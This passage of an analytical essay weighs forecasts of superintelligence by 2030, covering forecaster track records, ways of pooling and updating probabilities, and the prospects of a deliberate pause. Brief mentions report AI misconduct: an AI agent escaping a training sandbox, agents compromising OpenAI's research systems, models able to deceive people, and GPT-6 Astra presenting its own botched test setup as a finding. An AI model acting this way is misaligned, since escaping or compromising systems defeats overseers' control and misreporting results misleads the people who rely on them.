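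In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind AI within a few years. This would make experiments far easier, but Lambert doesn't think it would make the models "dramatically different in nature".

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer another alternative to superintelligence forecasts. By "normal" they mean a technology like electricity or the internet, which can transform society without behaving like a separate, autonomous species. They argue that before an invention has its effects, people have to turn it into useful products, learn to use them and reorganise their work around them. Faster progress in the laboratory speeds up the invention but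 not these later stages.

In July 2026, Narayanan wrote that the framework still holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through AI improving itself (Narayanan, 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*). Even then, he argued, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

In a later note on Anthropic's data about automated research, Narayanan separated six things that people often conflate: delegating tasks to AI, automating tasks, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. The main precedent is software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers and ship software only moderately faster. Narayanan expects people to keep doing the work that falls between well-specified tasks, so they would remain a bottleneck even if AI did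 all of those tasks.

This list resembles a chain of required steps, with five transitions. If each transition has a 70% chance, a forecaster who has seen only delegation would put the chance of an intelligence explosion at 17%. But METR's report suggests that Anthropic has already reached the fourth stage, faster progress, which would leave two transitions and a 49% chance. The forecaster must also judge whether AI caused the gains in speed and whether the remaining transitions would happen by 2030.

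Kokotajlo's answer to Erdil also applies here. If AI learns to do the work between tasks as easily as the tasks themselves, people stop being a bottleneck. Software engineering shows that people who expected full automation as soon as AI could write the code were wrong, but it isn't strong evidence against his answer, because the engineers were working with AI that still lacked judgement.

The framework describes what happens if AI doesn't start improving itself, and the forecaster has to estimate the chance that it will. The framework therefore gives no probability of superintelligence by 2030.

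Alexander gives separate estimates for inventing AI and for adopting it. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2034. He gives even odds that AI clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields follows within four years of AGI, and even odds that AI is actually doing half of knowledge jobs within ten years of AGI. Linear interpolation between his estimates, with "by 2027" taken as the end of that year, gives about a 14% chance that AI surpasses the top geniuses by the end of 2030 and about an 8% chance that it is doing half of knowledge jobs by then. He wrote before the November evidence, and the calculation assumes that the time from AGI to each milestone doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, which probably makes both results too low.

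### Tests on real work

Benchmarks usually consist of tasks that a computer can grade, so a high score may not mean that a model can do a job. Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for employees on any of the tasks. Graders gave Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index.

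The October round used 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes some of the failures. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing, and it reported this as a key finding about the models. An employee would have to redo such work, so even with a score of 65%, a person must still find and fix the mistakes.

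These failures are evidence against the shortest timelines. An AI doing research needs to notice when a surprising result comes from a faulty setup, and a company that relied only on AI researchers would have no human to catch the mistake. The failures also show that no publicly tested model is close to TED-AI in every area.

The result implies much less about 2030. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably and staff had started handing it over to AI. When a test drops the tasks AI has mastered, AI will tend to fail those that remain. The best average score also rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, though the scores may not be strictly comparable and the last few points may be the hardest to gain.

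Scores on the Remote Labor Index are also low but rising quickly. Human judges compare AI's work on real freelance projects with a paid professional's. The share of projects on which AI did at least as well rose from 2.5% to 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

How far such a test should move a forecast depends on how likely the result was if superintelligence will arrive by 2030, compared with if it won't. Suppose Epoch's result had a 95% chance if superintelligence will not arrive by 2030, and an 80% chance if it will, since AI could still be failing these tasks four years earlier. A forecaster who started at 50% should then move to 0.5 × 0.80 / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95), or 46%. The same result should lower a forecast for 2027 considerably more.

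Patel has argued for a year and a half that AI is a poor employee, and he still thinks so, but he has changed his mind about superintelligence. Earlier in 2026 he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that he expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. That describes TED-AI rather than superintelligence, and he gave no probability for it.

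Patel's main reason came from mathematics, where AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without showing that it could ask deep questions or invent new fields. He argues that AI research needs those abilities even less, because companies mostly want recipes that work and don't need to know why they work, so an AI that tirelessly combined known ideas might be enough. He also cites Anthropic's report that by August its AI led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

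The comparison with mathematics is only partly convincing, because ideas for training better models are slower and more expensive to check than proofs, and a badly designed experiment can produce a clear but wrong result. Patel's argument is stronger for improvements that a company can test in small, quick experiments, but it is still unclear how much of AI research consists of such improvements.

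## Weighing forecasts by track record and combining them

The methods covered so far give probabilities of superintelligence by 2030 from below 1%, on the most cautious reading of the surveys, to 80%, if the chance stays at one third every year. Anyone who needs a single number has to decide how much to trust each estimate, combine them, and revise the result when new evidence arrives. Nobody has a track record of forecasting superintelligence itself, so trust has to depend on how accurately forecasters have predicted smaller steps in AI progress.

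### How recent forecasts turned out

In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. Almost everyone had underestimated progress, superforecasters and the general public most of all. Company leaders had slightly overestimated it, but someone who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
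|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
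| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: median about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most about both benchmarks, so the typical forecast missed by more than his. On mathematics he was nearly as surprised as everyone else, having given a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027. Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

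Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose numbers halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in some period, steady progress on a log scale takes it from 10% to 20% in the same time, not to 12%.

Forecasts for a single year look better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median respondent in one survey expected a FrontierMath score of 40% at the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The median forecast was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, but too high on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, where it was 88% and the result was 81%. Todd's 32% figure for FrontierMath was for a year later than the survey's 40%, so whether forecasters underestimated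 progress depends partly on which forecasters are counted.

### The grading of AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*, by comparing how fast each quantity had moved with how fast they had predicted it would. In February 2026, progress averaged about 65% of the predicted pace across categories, or 75% when every prediction was weighted equally. By August, with more data, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%, which in Todd's view makes the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

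The scenario had superintelligence arriving at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication. At 90% of that pace it would take 37 months, until April 2028, and at 70% it would take 47 months, until March 2029. Slower growth in computing power and staff could push these dates back. In February, allowing for this slower growth moved Lifland and Kokotajlo's date for superintelligence from mid-2029 to mid-2030, close to the deadline.

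The measures behind the average differ widely. *AI 2027* predicted that the biggest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But the blog Second Thoughts objects that the 65% came mainly from measures like benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while uplift had moved at only 17% of the predicted pace. This objection matters a good deal for forecasts of superintelligence, because uplift drives the feedback loop far more than revenue does.

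By November, uplift looked quite different. Lifland and colleagues calculate that if METR's assessment of Anthropic is right, AI's acceleration of research is five months *ahead* of the scenario. Either uplift grew very quickly in nine months or one of the two estimates is far off.

### What the record implies for superintelligence

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the first results of the 2022 tournament whose questions included whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Thirty-eight of the 172 questions now have answers. Across four questions on AI progress, superforecasters had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while specialists had assigned them 24.6%.

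One way to turn a record like this into weights is to multiply each group's weight by the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

| Question | Superforecasters | Specialists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

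Multiplied together, the four ratios favour the specialists by 65 to 1. But multiplying them assumes that the four misses were independent, and they probably all happened because language models improved faster than superforecasters expected. If the misses count as one piece of evidence of average strength, the ratio is the fourth root of 65, or about 2.8 to 1.

On the Bostrom question, superforecasters gave a probability of 1% and specialists gave 9%. Weighting the two groups equally gives 5%, while favoring the specialists by 2.8 to 1 gives 7% and by 65 to 1 gives 9%. Reweighting can't move the answer outside the range of the original forecasts, so a forecaster who thinks all the groups expected progress to be too slow has to change the forecasts themselves. For example, halving every waiting time in the lognormal reading of LEAP's AGI forecast raises the probability by 2030 from about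 3% to 12%. This correction is arbitrary, though mild compared with the forecasting error on FrontierMath.

There are reasons not to correct too much. In the same tournament, both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Their median forecasts for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity were $4.50 and $3.50 a kilogram, but the actual cost was $7.50. An earlier analysis of Metaculus forecasts, published by Open Philanthropy, found that people had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The underestimates may therefore be specific to benchmarks, since companies train their models to do such tasks.

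Short-run accuracy may also be a poor guide to who is right about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. When superintelligence will arrive is a different question, but forecasting it poses a similar problem. A simple rule that extended current trends did at least as well as individual forecasters in the tournament. Someone could have used that rule to forecast every benchmark well without knowing whether AI will accelerate AI research.

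### AI forecasting systems

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. In a Metaculus tournament from January to April, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question, a lead small enough to be due to chance. A year earlier the lead had been 20 points. A 20-point lead means that the humans typically gave about 22% more probability to what happened, and a 1.25-point lead means about 1% more.

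The main dispute is over how the AI systems make their forecasts. Good Judgment, a forecasting company that employs superforecasters, complains in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench uses human forecasts from 2024, made by people working largely alone. It also points out that when GPT-4.5 was given market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Dominus (2026) calculated that, after correcting for the number of entrants, no human or AI entrant on ForecastBench had beaten the market price. A system that mostly copies prices can be very accurate on a question with a busy market, but there is no such market for superintelligence by 2030.

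The clearest advantage of AI forecasters is how much work they can do. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) estimates that an AI does in half an hour the research that would take a human forecaster a week. He works with the forecasting company Preseen, whose agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. For superintelligence, a system could estimate hundreds of linked probabilities and check that they are consistent, which human panels do badly. For instance, it could check that no later milestone is rated more likely than an earlier one.

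AI progress remains hard to forecast. Alexander calls the field a "forecasting anomaly" because the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem within the year, and it did in September. Some of the experts Alexander consulted see no anomaly, since events with a 5% probability should happen one time in twenty. But Todd's list makes it hard to believe that bad luck is the whole explanation.

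A likelier explanation is that forecasters habitually favour the status quo, which works well in other areas. Of the yes-or-no questions in the Metaculus tournament, 67% resolved to "no". Metaculus prompts its own bots with the advice that good forecasters favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That advice is sensible for predicting a central bank's next decision, but poor for predicting something that doubles every few months.

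The benchmarks also don't test forecasts several years ahead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the resolved questions are mostly very short-term. For now, an AI system's answer on superintelligence is one more estimate in the pool and shouldn't overrule the others.

### Two ways of pooling

Suppose three methods give probabilities of 5%, 30% and 80%. The simplest way to combine them is the arithmetic mean:

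(5% + 30% + 80%) / 3 = 38%

The alternative is to convert each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), take the geometric mean of the odds, and convert back:

pooled odds = (0.053 × 0.43 × 4)^(1/3) = 0.45

pooled probability = 0.45 / 1.45 = 31%

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean. If one of the sources is right and the others add nothing, but you can't tell which is which, then averaging the probabilities gives exactly the right answer. Arithmetic means also add up properly. Here are the same three forecasts with invented probabilities for later periods:

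| | By 2030 | 2031–2040 | Later or never | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 5% | 25% | 70% | 100% |
| Second forecast | 30% | 30% | 40% | 100% |
| Third forecast | 80% | 15% | 5% | 100% |
| Arithmetic mean | 38% | 23% | 38% | 100% (before rounding) |
| Geometric mean of odds | 31% | 23% | 30% | 84% |

One of the three outcomes must happen, so the probabilities in the bottom row should add up to 100%, but they add up to 84%. Rescaling them to 100% raises the 2030 figure from 31% to 37%, so the 2030 estimate depends on whether anyone also asked about the other periods.

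The geometric mean of the odds does better when the forecasters have seen different amounts of the same evidence. A commenter on the essay simulated experts who followed the same stream of news but stopped at different times. Extreme forecasts tended to come from those who had followed it longest, and the geometric mean gives such forecasts more influence. The commenter also reports that on single yes-or-no questions at Metaculus, the equivalent method of averaging the log odds consistently beats averaging the probabilities.

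That influence is a problem if an extreme forecast was made carelessly. Changing the 5% to 0.5% lowers the arithmetic mean only from 38% to 37%, but it lowers the geometric mean of odds from 31% to 17%. Some of the lowest figures for superintelligence come only from the tail of a curve fitted to survey responses, and it would be a mistake to let such a figure lower the combined forecast by 14 points.

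For superintelligence, the arithmetic mean seems the better default because the methods disagree mostly about whether AI research will accelerate itself, and one side is probably about right. The geometric mean makes more sense for combining forecasts from several people who use the same method. In this example, the choice of mean changes the result by 7 percentage points, much less than replacing one of the inputs could.

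Shared evidence is a bigger problem than the choice of formula. If five forecasters who all rely on METR's report each say 80%, counting them separately instead of as one forecast alongside the 5% and the 30% raises the arithmetic mean from 38% to 62%, even though the repeated forecasts add no new evidence. It is safer to combine the five into one estimate before pooling it with the others.

Combining forecasts can also give too little weight to independent evidence. Suppose two forecasters both start at 10% and move to 25%. If they found independent evidence, each finding triples the odds, so together they multiply the odds by nine and the combined forecast should be 50%, higher than either forecaster's own estimate. If both forecasters moved because they read the same report, the combined forecast should stay at 25%.

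### Updating on new evidence

Bayes' rule says how far evidence should move a probability. In terms of odds it is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. For example, a forecaster might start with a 30% probability, or odds of 0.43, of strong feedback, meaning that AI research will speed itself up without needing many more chips. If METR's report is three times as likely under strong feedback as under weak feedback, the new odds are 0.43 × 3 = 1.29, which is a probability of 56%.

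However, outsiders are relying on METR's published conclusion, and METR could have misread the data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence, and METR says that much of what it saw "had multiple plausible interpretations". Suppose METR would publish such a conclusion 60% of the time if feedback were strong and 20% of the time if it were weak, which gives the ratio of three. If the chance of a misreading that outsiders can't catch raises the 20% to 40%, the ratio drops to 1.5 and the new probability is only 39%. The redactions aren't a sign of weak feedback, because Anthropic would want to keep useful research from its competitors whether feedback was strong or weak.

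Suppose superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 with strong feedback and a 20% chance without it. The 30% prior for strong feedback then implies a 38% chance of superintelligence by 2030. Updating on the report raises that to 54% with a likelihood ratio of 3, or 43% with a ratio of 1.5. These inputs are invented, but they show that trust in the report can affect the forecast more than the pooling method does.

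The update is justified only if the original estimate left out the report. A pool that includes the AI Futures Project's November forecasts already reflects it.

The order of pooling and updating can matter as well. Suppose the 5%, 30% and 80% all predate some piece of evidence that triples the odds of superintelligence by 2030. With the geometric mean of odds, updating before or after pooling gives 57%. With the arithmetic mean, updating the pooled 38% gives 65%, while updating each forecast first and then averaging gives 54%. The 54% comes from keeping the weights equal, but the evidence also favours the forecaster who said 80%, who should now get more weight. Correcting the weights raises the 54% to 65%.

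The AI Futures Project's case was more extreme, because METR's result had less than a 4% chance under even its most aggressive model. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched a 1.7-fold acceleration, which treated that figure as certain. Strictly applying Bayes' rule would mean giving the matching simulations more weight while keeping the others. A 4% chance is odds of 1 to 24, so a likelihood ratio of three would raise the matching simulations' share only to 11%, and reaching 50% would take a ratio of 24.

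But 11% is probably too low, since it relies on the model's 4% being right, and the report is also evidence against the model. Suppose a forecaster was 80% confident in the model and gave the other 20% to a looser alternative in which a 1.7-fold acceleration had a 20% chance. If the acceleration is real, the forecaster's confidence in the model should fall from 80% to 44%. Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in their model's parameters and structure, but reached no strong conclusions about what had gone wrong.

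### Scoring forecasts before 2030

Scoring forecasts in 2031 would be too late to help people decide what to do now, so forecasters need questions that resolve sooner and a rule for scoring them. The Brier score is the squared error, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. ForecastBench converts it to a "Brier Index", on which always answering 50% scores 50% and perfect forecasts score 100%. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so zero is again perfect and worse forecasts are more negative. Under both the Brier and log scores, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

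The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. For the Olympiad gold medal, the superforecasters' 2.3% and the specialists' 8.6% have similarly bad Brier scores, 0.95 and 0.84, but their log scores are −3.8 and −2.5. The difference of 1.3 is the natural logarithm of 3.7, the ratio of the two forecasts and the factor by which that question favoured the specialists. Anyone who gave the event 0% would have a log score of minus infinity.

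A question is worth asking if people with different views of superintelligence would answer it differently. Another benchmark that everybody expects models to master won't separate them. In 2025 METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reported a pilot study on a better subject, the speed-up of AI research itself. Some candidates:

| Question | Deadline | Reason to ask |
|---|---|---|
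| Does an outside group with access like METR's find Anthropic progressing at three times its historical rate or faster? | End of 2027 | Strong feedback should keep increasing the pace |
| Does such a group find an acceleration of at least 1.5 times at a second company? | End of 2027 | The evidence so far comes mostly from one company |
| Does a model meet Epoch AI's standard for employees on half of the tasks in its real-work test? | End of 2027 | These tasks need judgement that benchmarks rarely test |
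| Does a leading company let AI choose and run most of its experiments without human approval? | End of 2028 | This is close to a superhuman AI researcher and easier to observe |
| Does Bostrom affirm that AGI exists? | 2030 | Superforecasters and specialists have already given probabilities |

The AI Futures Project's forecasters have made a bolder prediction that they can score in just over a year, giving probabilities of 35% to 65% for TED-AI before 2028. The result will be only weak evidence of who forecasts better. Whether or not TED-AI arrives by then, the forecaster at one end of the range will have given the actual outcome only 1.9 times the probability (65/35) that the forecaster at the other end gave it. Five independent questions with the same spread, all favouring the same forecaster, would raise that ratio to about 22.

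## How likely a pause is

The formula for an unconditional forecast includes P(S), the probability of a deliberate slowdown, which depends on how large a slowdown must be to count. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop the next one, so some slowing is practically certain. A worldwide halt is far less likely. A forecaster therefore needs a probability for each size of slowdown and an estimate of how much of that probability is due to campaigning.

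### What campaigners are asking for

PauseAI, an international protest group founded in 2023, makes the strongest demand. It wants a treaty that indefinitely halts training of the most powerful general AI systems, until developers can show that the systems are safe.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. Under the agreement, the US and China would lead a coalition that limits the computing power used in training, tracks AI chips and bans research towards superintelligence. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls this Plan S and considers it one of the deals worth negotiating. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, also collected over 50,000 signatures for a moratorium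 on superintelligence in 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety.

In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The first half of that definition is much easier to meet than ASI, so the ban could apply years before ASI is built.

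The AI Futures Project's Plan A would allow development to continue slowly. Axios' *First look* describes it as a "verified slowdown" agreed by the US and China that would delay superintelligence to 2040, with AI companies disclosing everything except their models' numerical weights.

The Pacing the Frontier letter of July 2026 asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, not that anyone use them yet. It had 1,134 signatories from leading AI companies at launch, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later there were 1,224, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

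Voluntary steps by companies are the weakest measures but the only ones already in force. In addition to the 14-day wait, Anthropic is delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that the 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. On the same day, 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that all AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may surpass people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

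| Proposal | Who would have to agree | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI's indefinite halt | Every country able to train frontier AI | Demand only |
| MIRI's agreement | The US and China, then other countries | Draft by a research group |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress and, unless it can override a veto, the president | Introduced, not law |
| Plan A | The US, China and other major powers | Published proposal |
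| Pacing the Frontier letter | The US government | Endorsed by OpenAI and Anthropic |
| OpenAI's shared limits | All the leading AI companies | Proposed without a threshold |
| Anthropic's wait and training delay | Anthropic | Announced; the wait is an experiment |

### The case against a pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development but against stopping it. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not build it safely.

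In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei explains why he supports pacing now when he saw little sense in it in 2023. The models of 2023 were too weak to show how a dangerous AI might behave, so researchers could not have done much with the extra time. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, which makes them worth studying. He thinks even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Pacing, as he defines it, gives companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, without halting training.

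Lifland disagrees about both the time needed and the order of events. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the US lead over China, so it probably requires an international deal. He wants the US to pause before any negotiation, partly to show China that it is serious. If China insisted on racing, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

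Others object that a pause might never end. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on a huge flow of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period of little funding and slow progress. If so, even a short pause could cause a long delay. Investors and companies would also have a strong reason to fight any pause, which would make one less likely.

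President Donald Trump has also resisted slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). His opposition matters more to the forecast than the quality of any argument, because he can veto legislation.

Some critics think companies' voluntary steps are far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's offer to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 km/h to 85 when they need to stop.

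The people with the most power over AI development mostly reject a halt, but several support some form of pacing. Their positions should lower a forecaster's probability of a long pause and raise the probability of a delay of weeks or months.

### From public opinion to a slowdown

A campaign can lead to a slowdown by persuading either the government or the companies. Public support may help with both, but a slowdown works only if someone enforces it and developers in other countries don't make up the lost time.

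**Public opinion** is the link with the best evidence. In a poll of 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points for the whole sample. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought it was developing too fast. In August, 59% of Americans wanted strict regulation of AI and 25% wanted minimal regulation, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*.

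CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports another September poll, which found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. That is closer to Amodei's position than to PauseAI's. People who think AI is moving too fast also may not support a particular law or vote for its sponsors. Neither party has yet turned the public's worry into an electoral advantage. Labow reports that 39% trust neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trust the Democrats and 21% the Republicans.

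**Legislation and executive action.** According to Cappelletti, the Sanders–Casar bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, a law he opposes would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers. A new president could sign one in 2029, but that would be too late to delay an AI that arrived in 2027 or 2028.

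The government can act faster without a new law. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in the summer to comply with export controls. Officials also forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Siegler (2026) notes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that in August the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release. These measures affect who can use a model and may not slow the training of the next one, but they show that an administration opposed to slowing AI will still restrict it when officials see a specific danger.

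The US government could probably go further. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that it could already, with almost no preparation, require companies to pace development. Their simplest option would require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. On this view, the main obstacle is a lack of political will.

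**Company decisions.** Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all sides cooperated, but each side gains by defecting whatever the others do. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals. The letter's signatories acknowledge that stepping aside alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. Amodei adds that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

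The companies have still slowed down more than this argument implies. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest deployment models for two weeks from 20 July, after finding that AI agents had compromised its research systems. It paused again in September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, and says this came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic's share price rose by about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its waiting period, according to Parekh, so investors did not obviously punish it. These steps are small, though, and a company that accepts a delay of two weeks may not accept one of a year. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns will become "commonplace" until the companies share safety standards.

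**Enforcement.** Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors have influence only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can report that a company has broken a commitment but can't fine the company.

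Companies can also keep a promise without slowing down much. When OpenAI restricted its own training in the summer, the computing power "moved rather than stopped", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. A rule against one activity may therefore speed up another, so inspectors would have to watch most of what a company does with its chips.

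**Other countries.** A US slowdown would hardly delay the first superintelligence if it let a Chinese company build one at about the time a US company would have. That is less likely if Chinese developers depend on US progress. Lifland and colleagues argue that slower US companies would leave Chinese ones with weaker models to imitate and less to steal. Amodei praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline is much easier to agree on than a limit on training because neither side gives up anything valuable.

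Multiplying conditional probabilities along the government's route and the companies' route gives a rough estimate. The numbers below are invented, and the event is a delay of at least a year in the arrival of a given milestone:

| Step, given the steps above it | Government route | Voluntary route |
|---|---|---|
| A binding rule, or an agreement between the leading companies, comes in time | 30% | 40% |
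| It holds long enough and really slows the work | 70% | 30% |
| Developers elsewhere don't make up the time | 50% | 50% |
| All three | 10.5% | 6% |

The two routes aren't independent, because China catching up would defeat both. If they were, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.895 × 0.94, or about 16%. A forecaster should also check whether the way a campaign wins the first step changes the chance of the second. For example, a campaign might double the chance of a law by accepting one too weak to slow AI development.

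### The Swift Centre panel

On 8 December 2026, the funder Macroscopic Ventures published forecasts it had commissioned from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation. A panel of experienced general forecasters, not AI specialists, estimated the probability that deliberate pacing would delay top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) by at least 1, 6, 12 and 24 months. They made separate estimates for pacing required by the US government and for pacing of any kind, including voluntary steps. Oscar reports in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* that the pooled probability of a delay of a year or more from any deliberate pacing was 19%.

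The forecasters agreed much less about short delays required by the government. Four gave a 25–30% chance that US rules would delay TED-AI by at least a month, and four gave 55–70%. The midpoints of the two ranges average 45%, but none of the eight forecasters gave that probability.

The lower group tended to expect TED-AI sooner. If TED-AI is only a year away, Congress and federal agencies have little time to act. Alarming progress could make them act faster, but Oscar expects the lack of time to matter more. A forecaster who accepts the AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 should therefore lean towards the lower group's estimates rather than the more hopeful group's.

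Some forecasters thought that a one-month delay might already be guaranteed if voluntary steps are included. Adding that delay to the AI Futures Project's November forecasts could count it twice, because those forecasts assume no more pacing than in the recent past and so may already allow for the steps companies had taken by then.

The forecasters disagreed about long delays mainly because of China. They differed on how quickly it would catch up if the US slowed down alone, and on how likely the two countries were to reach a deal. Their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would extend to two years ranged from 17% to 80%. Combined with the pooled 19% chance of a one-year delay, those estimates imply a 3% to 15% chance of a delay of two years or more. That range is also a rough upper limit on the chance that the strongest demands are met. A two-year worldwide halt that began before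 TED-AI would delay it by about two years, so such a halt can hardly be more likely than a two-year delay from all causes.

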